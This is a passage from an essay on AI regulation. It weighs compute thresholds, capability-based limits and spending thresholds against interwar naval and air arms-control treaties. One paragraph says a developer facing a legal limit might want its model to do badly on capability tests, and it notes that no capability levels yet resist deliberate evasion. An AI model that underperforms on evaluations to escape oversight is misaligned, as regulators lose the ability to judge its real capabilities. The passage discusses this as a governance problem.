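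Sara Hooker, then head of the research laboratory at the AI company Cohere, made the best-known case against compute thresholds. In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Hooker (2024) questions whether bigger models are always more capable and whether risk changes at a particular amount of compute. She calls thresholds written into law shortsighted, because the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changing quickly. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* recommends thresholds that change over time, clearer rules for counting operations, and other ways to choose models for scrutiny. Cohere develops models, so it has an interest in how governments regulate them.

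Her objection is strong against a fixed number that decides everything by itself, but weaker against the EU's system, in which the threshold creates only a presumption. Officials can also designate an efficient model below the threshold, though only if they know about it, and its developer may have no duty to tell them.

Heim and Koessler suggest studying effective compute as a measure, but estimates of efficiency differ so much that a developer and a regulator could give very different figures for the same model. Horsepower was also an imperfect measure, but the League's experts could at least test an engine's power on a bench.

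### Rules based on capability or on the developer

Finke also considers limiting what AI systems can do instead of how much compute they use. A treaty might prohibit systems that can copy themselves without help, carry out cyberattacks at a certain level, or do a large share of the mental work that people do today. Developers could not get round such a limit by writing software that needs less compute. The naval powers could have put a similar test in their treaty, for example by agreeing to hold a new conference as soon as a carrier aircraft could deliver a 1,000-pound bomb in a dive. That would have brought the review forward by more than a year.

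A navy had good reason to want its bomber to do well in trials, but a developer facing a legal limit might prefer its model to do badly. Finke notes that nobody has yet defined capability levels that would withstand deliberate evasion. Tests can also come too late, because they can find a dangerous capability only after training has produced it, and by then somebody may already have stolen or copied the model. Regulators can reduce this risk by testing at intervals during training, but they need to know that a large run is under way, which is a reason to keep counting compute.

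Another option is to regulate any developer that spends more than a certain amount on AI research, whatever the size of its models. California's SB 53 partly does this by reserving its heaviest duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. A spending threshold resembles the spending limit that Britain proposed for air forces in 1930, which would have covered better aircraft as well as more of them. A large AI company could not escape such a rule by training its models more efficiently. However, the rule would miss a small company or criminal group that adapts a downloaded model, as a compute threshold probably would too.
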